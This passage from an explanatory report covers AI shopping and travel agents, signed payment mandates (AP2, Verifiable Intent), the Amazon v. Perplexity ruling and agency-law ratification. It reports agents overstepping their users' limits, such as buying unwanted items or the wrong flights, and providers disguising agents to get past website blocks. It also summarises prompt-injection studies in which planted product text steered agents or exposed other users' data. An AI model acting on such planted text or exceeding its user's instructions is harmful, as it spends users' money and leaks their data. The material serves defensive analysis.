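In one experiment, models saw pairs of cases with identical messages, whose claim was true in one case and false in the other. Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super chose the protected action, such as a payment, more often when the message was presented as coming from an authenticated delegate. The rate rose by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false, and by a similar amount when it was true. The models could not tell the cases apart, so the increase reflects greater trust rather than better judgment.

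A check in the payment tool worked better than relying on the model. When the proof of approval was invalid, Nemotron and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the action in more than half of the trials, but the tool blocked every request. The check can't catch a false approval from someone entitled to sign, although requiring two signatures out of three would force an attacker to compromise two people.

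In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) found that AI-written summaries and memory notes sometimes dropped the label "unverified" from an approval, which made AI reviewers more likely to accept the approval.

### A working rule for the agent

The cases and experiments suggest that when someone else tells an AI agent what its user wants, the agent should trace the claim to something the user did, check that this act covers the request, and inquire further when the stakes are higher. Suppose Dana has told her agent that her sister is coming on the trip and may arrange the meals.

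| Message to the agent | What Dana did | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Her sister, from her usual number, moves a dinner that is free to cancel | Put her sister in charge of meals | Move it and tell Dana |
| Her sister, from a new number, asks for Dana's passport details | Nothing that covers this | Refuse and tell Dana |
| Her sister says Dana approved the $600 hotel change | Nothing that covers hotels | Ask Dana first |
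| A tour company's AI agent says Dana approved a $150 excursion | Nothing the agent can find | Ask Dana, even if the message is signed |

If a question costs $2, as before, asking about the hotel is worth it when the message has more than a 1 in 300 chance of being wrong, assuming Dana would catch a false claim.

The agent should ask Dana, using an account or number that she gave it herself. A second message from her sister's phone adds little if someone has stolen the phone, and an accomplice might answer any number that the message supplies.

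## Signed records of what the user authorized

An airline that receives an order from Dana's agent has to guess from her login, stored card and earlier bookings whether she allowed it. Payment companies want to replace that guess with evidence. Their protocols attach a signed digital record to the order, called a mandate, that states what the user allows an AI agent to buy and on what terms.

Google proposed one such protocol, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), with PayPal and other companies in September 2025. *Agent Payments Protocol* (Mehrotra, 2025) describes PayPal's support for the launch design, which had three mandates. A user present at checkout signed a cart mandate. To have the agent buy something later, a user signed an intent mandate, which set conditions such as a budget. A payment mandate then showed the bank and card network that an agent was involved.

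Google released version 0.2 in April 2026, according to the security analysis *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026). This version has only two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either type can be closed, meaning it applies to one finished basket, or open, meaning it sets limits for a basket the agent hasn't put together yet.

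### Who checks what

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles, though one company can play several of them.

| Role | Job | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, assembles the basket and pays | Nothing that others rely on |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user the mandates on a screen | That the user approves them |
| Merchant | Makes the offer and completes the sale | That the basket is the one it offered and fits the checkout mandate |
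| Credential provider | Supplies the payment method, as a digital wallet does | That the payment fits the payment mandate |
| Merchant's payment processor | Processes the charge | That the payment credential is for this basket |

The design doesn't rely on the shopping agent behaving well. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats preventing prompt injection as infeasible and counts every language model as a potential attacker. The trusted surface therefore can't use a language model, and ordinary code has to do all the checks.

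The merchant signs the basket, and both closed mandates contain the same hash of it. A thief who steals the payment mandate can't use it to pay for something else, because the hashes won't match. The merchant and the payment processor each return a signed receipt that records whether they accepted the mandate.

In a dispute, a reviewer can recompute the hashes to confirm that the mandates and receipts belong together. The merchant or the shopping agent can supply the checkout records, and the payment companies can supply the payment records. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records or how to decide the dispute.

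### Dana signs the final basket

Suppose Dana has her phone with her when the agent finds the $1,900 flights. The purchase goes like this:

1. The airline signs a basket that lists the flights and the price.
2. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows Dana the purchase, and she approves it with a face scan.
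4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for this basket.
5. The airline checks the checkout mandate against the basket it signed, and its processor takes the payment.

Dana can catch the wrong weekend at step 3 if the screen shows the dates, but AP2 leaves the contents of a basket to the merchant and the shopping system. AP2's *Agent Authorization* includes sample text for a confirmation screen for a $150 pet rabbit, listing the merchant, item, quantity, price and total. In the same format, Dana might see one round-trip flight for $1,900, with no dates or refund terms. The agent also sends the screen text separately from the mandates, so the trusted surface has to check that the text matches them.

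How well the mandates prove Dana's approval depends on whose key signs them. In one arrangement, the trusted surface signs with a credential that an outside organization, such as her bank, has issued to her. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after its trusted surface has recorded her approval. The second arrangement is simpler, but the record amounts to the provider's word that Dana agreed. If she later complains that the agent made a mistake, the main evidence against her comes from the agent's provider.

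### Dana signs only limits

Suppose Dana wants the agent to book while she is at work. The agent has to repeat back its interpretation of her request, and she approves open mandates on the trusted surface. The mandates include the agent's public key so that other software can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds flights, it signs the closed mandates itself. The airline and the credential provider then check them against Dana's limits.

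AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two kinds of limit on a basket: a list of merchants and a list of acceptable items, identified by product number. AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds limits on the amount, the payee, the payment method and repeated payments. Its date limit applies to when the payment happens, not when Dana travels.

An item list can't yet cover several baskets, so the simplest arrangement is one pair of open mandates for the flights and another for the hotel, each with a limit of $2,500. Dana told the agent to book July 10 to 17, but the agent leaves the dates out of the mandates because no standard limit covers them. It then chooses nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend.

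| Check on the flights | Result |
|---|---|
| Dana's approval has a valid signature | Pass |
| The agent that she approved signed the closed mandates | Pass |
| The mandates haven't expired | Pass |
| The airline is on her list | Pass |
| The price is no more than $2,500 | Pass |
| The trip runs from July 10 to 17 | Nobody checks |
| The ticket is refundable, or Dana has approved it | Nobody checks |

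The agent could restrict the dates indirectly by listing particular flights as the only acceptable items. But it would have to choose those flights before Dana signed, which removes much of the benefit of signing in advance. And if the agent had misread her dates, it would list the wrong flights.

Her best chance to catch the error is when the agent repeats the task back to her, but she can correct the wrong dates only if the agent includes them. If it shows only a beach trip with flights for up to $2,500, she won't see the mistake.

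### What each signature proves

The two versions of Dana's booking involve four kinds of signature, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Signature | Identity | Permission | Wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline signs the basket | The offer came from the airline | Nothing about Dana | Nothing about Dana |
| Dana approves the final basket | Someone passed the check on her device | The agent may buy these flights at this price | Good evidence, if the screen showed the dates and refund terms |
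| Dana approves limits | Someone passed the check on her device | This agent may buy anything within the limits | Evidence only of the limits on the screen |
| The agent signs the basket | The agent with the approved key signed | The purchase is allowed if it passes the checks | Only what the agent chose |

Either of Dana's approvals would be more useful to the airline than a stored card. An approval is her own act, and the airline receives it as part of the order, so it is strong evidence of apparent authority. She would find it hard to disown flights that fit the limits she signed.

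The airline profits from the sale it is checking, but ignoring a limit would be risky because a reviewer could repeat the check during a dispute.

### Verifiable Intent and the Trusted Agent Protocol

Mastercard introduced a related system, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorized and says Mastercard developed it with Google.

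*Quantifying Trust* (2026) explains the layers of that record. A root credential ties the user to a cryptographic key, and the user then signs limits for the agent. When the agent buys something, it signs two final records, one with the payment details for the card network and one with the basket for the merchant. Each company sees only the parts it needs to check.

Google and Mastercard have contributed both systems to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the way companies define and communicate a user's consent, and Verifiable Intent as the way they prove it afterward. The two overlap a good deal because both rely on signed limits and use the same credential format. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* names two FIDO working groups, on agent authentication and on payments, that will continue the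 standards work.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, identifies the agent itself. The agent signs its requests to a merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature against the public keys of agents that Visa has approved. Each signature covers a particular site and expires within minutes, so a copied signature is of little use on another site or at a later time. The airline can tell a recognized shopping agent from a malicious bot, but it learns nothing about Dana's refund rule.

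Companies have announced more than they have visibly deployed. PayPal's 2025 announcement mostly described how it could apply AP2. Mastercard said in March that it would build Verifiable Intent into its Agent Pay service in the following months. In 2026, Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 system to test, so they built their own.

Merchants can also sell to agents without using mandates. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a shopping standard that AP2 works with. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* makes mandates an optional extension, and merchants that support the extension have to declare it.

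### Attacks that leave the signatures valid

In January 2026, Debi, Zhu and Gupta tested the three-mandate design by asking a shopping agent for outdoor basketball shoes (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026). When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. Without the instruction, its rankings fit the request. In another experiment, a dishonest user got the agent to expose someone else's data in 2 of 10 trials. Ten trials of one shopping task are too few to establish a reliable rate, but they show that an agent can be misled without a forged signature.

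Someone might also use a genuine mandate twice or send it to the wrong merchant. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, simulated both attacks at eBay. A system that checked only signatures and expiry dates unsurprisingly stopped none of them, since it didn't look for reuse. All of the attacks failed when the system accepted each mandate only once, and only for the intended task, agent and merchant. The checks took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second.

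Version 0.2 of AP2 added defenses against reuse of an open mandate, but they depend partly on the shopping agent's software. That software must not sign a second basket under the same mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. The payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

Aviv and colleagues looked for weaknesses throughout version 0.2. They listed 48 threats, rated eight as high risk in at least one type of system, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight on their own testbed. One of the eight was false information that reaches the agent before anyone signs. They also warned that a user might approve a purchase from a marketplace without seeing which seller will supply the goods.

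In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) attacked the unmodified sample code for version 0.2. They tested three kinds of misleading product description on two small Gemini models, the sample code's default and its successor.

| What the merchant's text does | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to look up another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% |
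| Tells the agent to change the basket, for example by raising a price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% |
| Falsely claims that a costlier product has replaced a cheaper one | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |

The false claim about a replacement contains no instruction that a model could recognize and reject. It succeeded only 23.3% of the time against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so moving to the newer model made the agent easier to mislead. The claim worked to some extent on all 17 Google models tested, but only 1.2% of the time on a model from another company.

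These rates don't measure money lost, because the sample is for purchases that a user confirms at the end. A careful user could spot an added item or a higher price. The false claim is harder to catch because the screen would show the costlier product at its correct price, and the user wouldn't know that the cheaper one was still for sale.

The sample agent also put no limits in its mandates, and AP2's software finds no violations when the list of limits is empty. A separate sample, for purchases made while the user is away, does limit the payee and the amount.

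### Proof of intent or proof of approval

AP2 is meant to provide "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent" to address the problem of agents misinterpreting their users. "Non-repudiable" means that a signer can't credibly deny having signed. Fourez similarly describes Verifiable Intent as capturing the consumer's specific instructions.

An example in *RAILS* (2026) shows why this claim is too strong. A user needs a 100-watt charger and lets an agent spend up to $60 at approved merchants. The agent buys a charger, and the Verifiable Intent record passes every check because the merchant and price are within the limits. But the charger doesn't meet the 100-watt requirement, which the signed record left out.

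Aashis Luitel's Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may each have accurate records, but none of them connects the charge to the task the user set.

Requiring a mandate would help in that case. An agent with permission only to search would have no mandate to show, so the shop could refuse the order. The same check could have stopped Operator from buying the $31 eggs. It helps much less when the user does want to buy something and the agent chooses badly, as with Dana's flights.

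Under AP2's own dispute rules, mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw, once a reviewer has verified them. This narrower claim is easier to defend, although even an accurate screen doesn't prove that Dana read it.

Version 0.2 may also preserve less of what Dana originally asked for. Louck and colleagues describe the earlier intent mandate as a goal in the user's own words, such as a particular running shoe in men's size 10. The standard fields in version 0.2 hold limits that a computer can check, but none holds the original request. Dana's instruction to travel from July 10 to 17 would remain in her conversation with the agent, outside the signed record.

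That conversation matters because actual authority depends on what Dana told the agent. In Fortune, Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original request and turn it into limits that the user approves before the agent starts. A reviewer could then compare the request with the limits and see that the dates were missing from the limits.

### Adding conditions and priorities

AP2 lets anyone define a new kind of limit by giving it a unique name, a data format and a rule for checking it. Airlines could agree on a limit for travel dates, and a booking for the wrong weekend would then fail the check. A merchant must reject any limit it doesn't recognize, so a date limit would protect Dana even before every airline supported it. Until then, however, airlines that didn't support it would also reject her agent's valid bookings.

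AP2's limits can only pass or fail, so they can't express Dana's refund rule, which is that the agent must ask her before buying a nonrefundable ticket. If an airline can't evaluate a limit, its error message can prompt the agent to get Dana's direct approval. But if the airline understands the limit and the ticket breaks it, the refusal is final under AP2. The agent could start a new purchase for Dana to approve in person, but the mandate wouldn't include that instruction.

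Adding a third possible result, "ask the user", would fill that gap, much as the IETF's Txn Challenge proposal would for access tokens. Merchants can already require confirmation when they aren't sure they can meet a request, so this change would mainly let users do the same.

Louck and colleagues' defense instead asks the user before the agent chooses the more expensive of two matching items. The defense blocks changes to the basket by comparing it with the products and prices the merchant originally displayed, but it can't block a false claim that leads the agent to a costlier product. It skips the question if the user has set a budget, so under Dana's $2,500 limit, a false claim that a $1,500 fare had sold out could lead the agent to choose the $1,900 flights without asking her. Dana would presumably prefer the cheaper fare, even though both are within her limit.

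Recording the user's priorities could help the agent make such choices. Dana might record, for example, that being near the beach matters more to her than saving money. A merchant couldn't enforce these priorities, because it sees only its own offer and not the alternatives the agent rejected. A hotel that knew her priorities might also charge her more. It would be safer for the agent's provider to keep them in a signed record and disclose them only in a dispute. A reviewer could then compare her priorities with the options the agent considered, if the agent had saved those too.

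*RAILS* adds a check on what the user receives, such as whether the charger that arrives is 100 watts. A similar check could confirm that Dana's hotel is within a kilometer of the coast.

Every extra condition also gives Dana more to read before she signs, and the tests of permission prompts showed how quickly people stop paying attention. Travel dates and refund terms are the best conditions to add first, because a computer can check both and a mistake about either could cost her the whole $1,900.

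## Getting permission from the website as well as the user

A signed mandate shows what Dana allows her AI agent to do, but not whether the airline allows AI agents on its website.

Dana can pass on only the rights she has. If her ticket gets her into an airport lounge, she can authorize an assistant to fetch the coat she left there, but he still needs the lounge's permission to enter. Online accounts raise the same problem. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who writes that someone using an account with the holder's approval has "narrower rights only to act as the account holder's agent."

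### Amazon's objection to Comet

The leading case on this problem, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon when a user asks.

Comet runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser then makes the next request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and the court later decided the appeal on that basis.

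According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Much of the dispute was about the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software making a request. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant.

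Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that it and Perplexity had agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity later brought it back disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising and upselling.

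### The March 2026 injunction

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Judge Maxine Chesney found that the Assistant entered accounts with the users' permission. On March 9, 2026, she still granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California.

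Power Ventures ran a site that brought people's social media accounts together, and Facebook users had given it access to theirs. Facebook told the company to stop, but it continued a promotional campaign that sent messages through Facebook. The Ninth Circuit held that the company needed permission both from the users, who controlled their data and pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

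Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had likewise continued after Amazon refused. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

### Who accessed Amazon's computers

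According to a Reuters story on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the appeal hearing in June that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. That analogy would have helped Amazon, because the users in *Power Ventures* had also given access to their accounts.

The three judges used a different analogy when they vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026. In their view, the user enters Amazon's computers herself, and the Assistant helps her carry out particular acts there.

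The judges started with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. They concluded that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They were interpreting one statute, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether software can be an agent in other areas of law.

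Even with the Assistant treated as a tool, the judges had to decide whether Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers, because "whoever" includes companies. They took the meaning of access from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that defines it as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity's servers had received screenshots and sent back instructions, and the judges held that this alone does not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

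The judges did not overrule *Power Ventures*, but they narrowed it. The earlier decision had assumed without discussion that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether that access was authorized. A website can still rely on the rule that a provider needs permission from both the user and the website, but it must first show that the provider accessed its computers.

The California claim failed for the same reason, though the reasoning fits that law less well. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the law also applies to a person who causes unauthorized access. Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions for navigating the site, so Amazon has a plausible argument that Perplexity at least helps to cause the access.

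The judges were also concerned about users, because the CFAA is a criminal law and, on Amazon's reading, a shopper who asked the Assistant to find a product might be guilty of aiding a crime.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a user, but the court considered this argument weak and abstract. The court also found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing.

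### What the court left open

The judges ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win its two computer-access claims on the evidence so far. The decision does not establish a general right to send an AI agent anywhere the user can go. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had proved the required loss. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass.

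Agents that run on the provider's servers, such as OpenAI's dots, are another open question. If a dot opens a store's website from its cloud computer, the store could argue that OpenAI, rather than the user, is accessing the store's servers. The legal result could differ from Comet's because of where the software runs, even if the user gave the same instruction and the store received the same sequence of page requests.

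Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service, as LinkedIn did against hiQ Labs. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ's automated copying of public LinkedIn pages was not access "without authorization". But the trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

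A contract claim might be brought against the user instead of the provider. The Ninth Circuit's footnote on this point refers to Amazon's terms "for its users", and the law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks what the ruling means for those users. If Dana accepts a store's terms and then sends an agent that the terms prohibit, she may have broken the contract herself.

In August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, arguing that it had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for AI agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling stands, and the lawsuit continues in the district court.

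### Wu's test: whose errand is it?

Wu argues that the location of the software is a poor long-term test, because providers are moving agents onto their own servers. He proposes that courts ask whose purposes the agent serves. If the agent follows the user's directions, courts would presume that its provider shares her authorization to use the site. The website could overcome that presumption by showing that the provider had used the session for its own purposes.

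He draws on two earlier cases to argue that choosing an unwelcome tool doesn't cancel a right to enter:

- In *Van Buren*, a police sergeant took money to run a license plate search. He was entitled to use the database, so the Supreme Court held that his improper purpose did not make the search a violation of the CFAA.
- In *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, a support company used automated tools to download files for Oracle's customers. Oracle's terms banned the tools, but the Ninth Circuit held that using a banned method did not violate California's computer-access law when the customers had a right to the files.

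Applying Wu's test to an agent in Dana's hotel account shows where it works well and where it gets harder.

| What happens in Dana's account | Whose purpose it serves | Likely result under Wu's test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent books the room she asked for | Dana's | The provider inherits her authorization |
| The provider analyzes screenshots to choose the next click | Dana's | The provider inherits her authorization |
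| The provider copies room prices for a database it sells | The provider's | The hotel can pursue a CFAA claim |
| The agent books the wrong weekend by mistake | Dana's, though badly | The provider inherits her authorization |
| Planted text makes the agent send her booking history to a stranger | An attacker's | The provider probably keeps her authorization |

The test works well for the first three cases. It would also explain the result in *Power Ventures*, because the promotional campaign served the company's own business.

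The last two cases show that Wu's test differs from the agency law he bases it on. A human agent who booked a weekend that Dana had clearly ruled out would lack actual authority, even if no one else benefited. Under Wu's test, the provider loses its protection only by pursuing its own ends. That is a sensible limit for a hacking law, since a provider shouldn't face criminal charges for a software error, but it means that an agent can inherit Dana's right to enter the site and still do unauthorized things there.

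Proof is a bigger problem, because the hotel sees the page requests but not Dana's instruction or what the provider later does with the screenshots. Wu answers that the hotel can examine the requests and get the rest through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. But discovery helps only once the hotel has enough information to bring a case.

### The website's reasons to refuse

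Websites can have good reasons to refuse agents even when the agents do what their users want. Suppose a hotel chain learns that attackers can hijack one provider's agents with planted text, so it blocks those agents. The provider then disguises them as ordinary browsers and sends them back to finish their users' bookings. The provider would keep the presumption because the agents are still doing what their users asked, even though the hotel chain had a good reason to block them.

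In discussing disguised agents, Wu argues that Amazon blocked users' choice of software but left their logins valid, so the block was a contract term enforced by code. The Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren* whether such terms count under the CFAA. Wu thinks websites should protect themselves with technical measures, contract claims and the power to close accounts. Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of users who direct AI agents in violation of those terms, but Wu found no evidence in the record that it had done so over the Assistant.

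Those remedies suit a commercial dispute better than a criminal law does. But they leave the hotel either trying to detect the disguised agents, which may be difficult, or punishing customers who may not know that their provider disguises its agents.

Giving websites a veto backed by the CFAA would have drawbacks too. A store could use the veto to keep out a rival's shopping agent, as Perplexity accuses Amazon of doing. Wu points out that Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which makes purchases on other retailers' sites. The veto could also apply to journalists and researchers who study online platforms with tools that volunteers allow to access their accounts, as the Knight First Amendment Institute argued in its brief in the case.

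Goldman doubts there is an easy answer. Website operators need to be able to fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more control than they need.

Requiring agents to identify themselves would help with security, because websites could watch for hijacked agents or limit what they can do. But websites could also use this identification to block every agent, so the requirement would restore much of their veto unless the law also limited the reasons for blocking.

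### What each side can check first

Before Dana connects her agent to an account, she can check whether the website's terms allow AI agents and, if they don't, whether the website can close her account. Losing an account that holds her July flights would matter much more than losing one she opened yesterday. She can also find out whether the agent sends images of her account pages to the provider, and what the provider does with them.

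The provider can check whether the website has objected to the provider's agents and whether the provider's own servers will contact the website directly, since both affect the provider's risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It should also make sure it uses the session only for the user's task, and check whether the website has an approved way for agents to use it. Shopify, for example, lets AI agents find products and check out through Shopify's own systems.

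The website can check whether its terms clearly mention AI agents and whether a visiting agent identifies itself. If the agent doesn't, the website may still be able to recognize it. Amazon's engineers built a digital fingerprint of Comet's agent from network traffic and browser data, according to a declaration that Wu cites.

An OAuth connection can give an agent both Dana's permission and the airline's for whatever the token covers, because Dana approves the connection and the airline issues the token. An agent that logs in with her password has only her permission.

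## Approving or rejecting an act after it is done

Dana's agent may have bought flights that she never allowed, even if the airline permitted the agent on its website. Once she finds out, agency law lets her reject the purchase or ratify it. Ratification gives the purchase the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. Sections 4.01 to 4.08 of the Restatement set the conditions for ratification.

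### What counts as ratification

A principal can ratify only what someone did, or claimed to do, on the principal's behalf. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services* (2018), a marketing firm sent text messages advertising payday loans. According to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, the lenders could not have ratified the messages because the firm was not their agent and didn't claim to be. Whether software can claim to act for someone is disputed, but the company providing it may be the agent instead. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood suggest that if the company running a shopping agent exceeded its authority, a court might ask whether the customer had ratified what the company did.

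The principal also has to show assent, in words or through conduct. DeMott, in *Ratification*, stresses that the assent must be to a specific act. She cites *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case in which a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund, and the insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking this payment. But nothing he had signed suggested ratification, and the court would not find it without more facts.

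US law doesn't require a principal to tell the third party that she has ratified an act, so Dana could ratify the flights by clicking "Keep" in her agent's app, even if the airline never heard about it. Under Dutch law, she would have to tell the airline.

Assent counts only if the principal knows the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of all relevant events. The notes to California's civil jury instructions (CACI) add that ratification by conduct requires as much knowledge as ratification in words. The one exception is a principal who knows that some facts are missing and approves the act anyway, and so takes the risk of what those facts turn out to be.

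Timing matters because the principal decides with hindsight. If the airline had no other way to hold Dana to the $1,900 flights, she could ratify the purchase if the fare rose to $2,600 and reject it if the fare fell to $1,200. DeMott compares this power to an option. US law limits it by letting the third party withdraw any time before ratification. Section 4.05 also bars a ratification so late that it would be unfair to the third party. English law doesn't allow the third party to withdraw. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, let the third party set a reasonable deadline for ratification, according to UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*.

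Under section 4.07, a principal who ratifies a transaction must ratify all of it. In *Navrides v. Zurich* (1971), a client sued to enforce a settlement that her representative had made without authority. The Supreme Court of California held that by suing, she had also ratified his authority to collect the payment. The rule also covers the means an agent used. If Dana's agent got a hotel discount by falsely stating that Dana was over 65, and she kept the room after learning this, she would be responsible for the lie.

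A principal who ratifies an act usually gives up any claim against the agent for exceeding its authority. Section 4.02 of the Restatement makes an exception for a principal who ratifies to avoid a loss. In its example, an agent lends out the principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal can file a claim in the bankruptcy and still sue the agent. Likewise, Dana could use a ticket that nobody will refund and keep any claim against whoever was responsible for buying it.

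### The letter in the mail

Suppose a literary agent is authorized to sell only an author's book rights. On Monday, the author mails the agent permission to sell film rights as well. The agent signs a film deal on Tuesday, and the letter arrives on Thursday.

The author wanted a film deal on Tuesday, but the agent had no actual authority to make one, because he didn't yet know that she wanted it. The letter doesn't ratify the deal, because she wrote it before he made the deal. It authorizes only what he signs from Thursday on.

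If the author approves the deal on Friday, the law treats it as though her agent had been authorized to make it on Tuesday. Her approval changes the deal's legal effect but not what happened before it. The studio could still have withdrawn on Wednesday, and the author could have refused to approve the deal. The agent also breached his duty to stay within his authority, even if her approval means that he owes her nothing for the breach.

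An AI agent's log should record the time of the agent's act and the time of the user's approval in separate entries. If the user's later approval only changes a purchase's status to "authorized", anyone checking how often the agent exceeds its instructions will miss that purchase.

### Silence and kept benefits

A person can silently ratify an unauthorized act by keeping what it produced. In *Rakestraw v. Rodrigues* (California Supreme Court, 1972), a husband forged his wife Joyce's signature on a $75,000 note, secured by her property, to finance a supermarket. She learned of the forgery within days, and a lawyer advised her to report it. Instead she claimed to own the store and went there every day. She sought a remedy only three years later, after the business and the marriage had failed and she had been sued over the note.

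The court held that she had ratified the forgery and threw out a $30,000 verdict against her husband's associate, whom she accused of helping. She argued that she had no real choice because the loan money was already spent. The court answered that she could still have told the lender that the signature wasn't hers. Likewise, Dana only needs to object to the flights to reject them, whether or not she gets her money back.

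Silence is harder to interpret when the principal has objected a little. In the Ninth Circuit's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds* (2019), debt collectors had allegedly made illegal automated calls on behalf of the owner of some student loans. The owner's audits found improper calls, and it recommended corrective action. But it kept accepting the payments and didn't object when the same collectors stayed on. Two of the three judges held that a jury could find that the owner had ratified the calls, either because it knew about them or because it knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated.

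Judge Jay Bybee dissented. The owner had asked for the problems to be fixed, which Bybee considered the opposite of approval. He called the majority's inference "pure speculation" because no collector had testified about how it interpreted the owner's silence. His point matters for software because silence conveys assent only if the people involved would expect an objection.

Legal systems differ in how they treat a principal's silence when the third party asks whether the principal approves the act. In Germany, a principal who doesn't reply within two weeks is treated as having refused. DeMott reports that one version of the Principles of European Contract Law treated failure to reply in time as ratification, but that a later version reversed the rule.

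### What a review screen has to show

Many AI agents keep an activity log that users can check. If Dana never opens an entry, she learns nothing from it, so her silence about it can't be informed assent. A click is better evidence of assent, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the screen showed when she clicked.

| What Dana sees | What she clicks | What the click shows |
|---|---|---|
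| "Trip booked, $4,300" | "OK" | She received a message |
| The flights' dates, price and refund terms | "Keep these flights" | Strong evidence of ratification |
| "34 actions this week" | "Approve all" | Little about any one action |
| "34 actions, one outside your rules", with a link | "Approve all", without opening the link | She may have accepted the risk |

The last row follows from the exception for principals who know they lack facts. In an opinion published by the Arkansas Judiciary, a principal knew of an unauthorized contract, let the work go ahead and enjoyed the benefits. Not knowing the details did not protect that principal. In the third row, by contrast, Dana has no warning that anything is wrong, and her approval is almost completely open-ended.

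For Dana's click to count as informed approval of the flights, the screen should show her the dates, the full price, the refund terms and her original instruction. It should also show whether she can still cancel, until when and at what cost, and any commission the provider earned on the sale. Under section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, consent to a conflict of interest is generally valid only if the agent has disclosed the material facts, and only for a specific act or an expected type of act.

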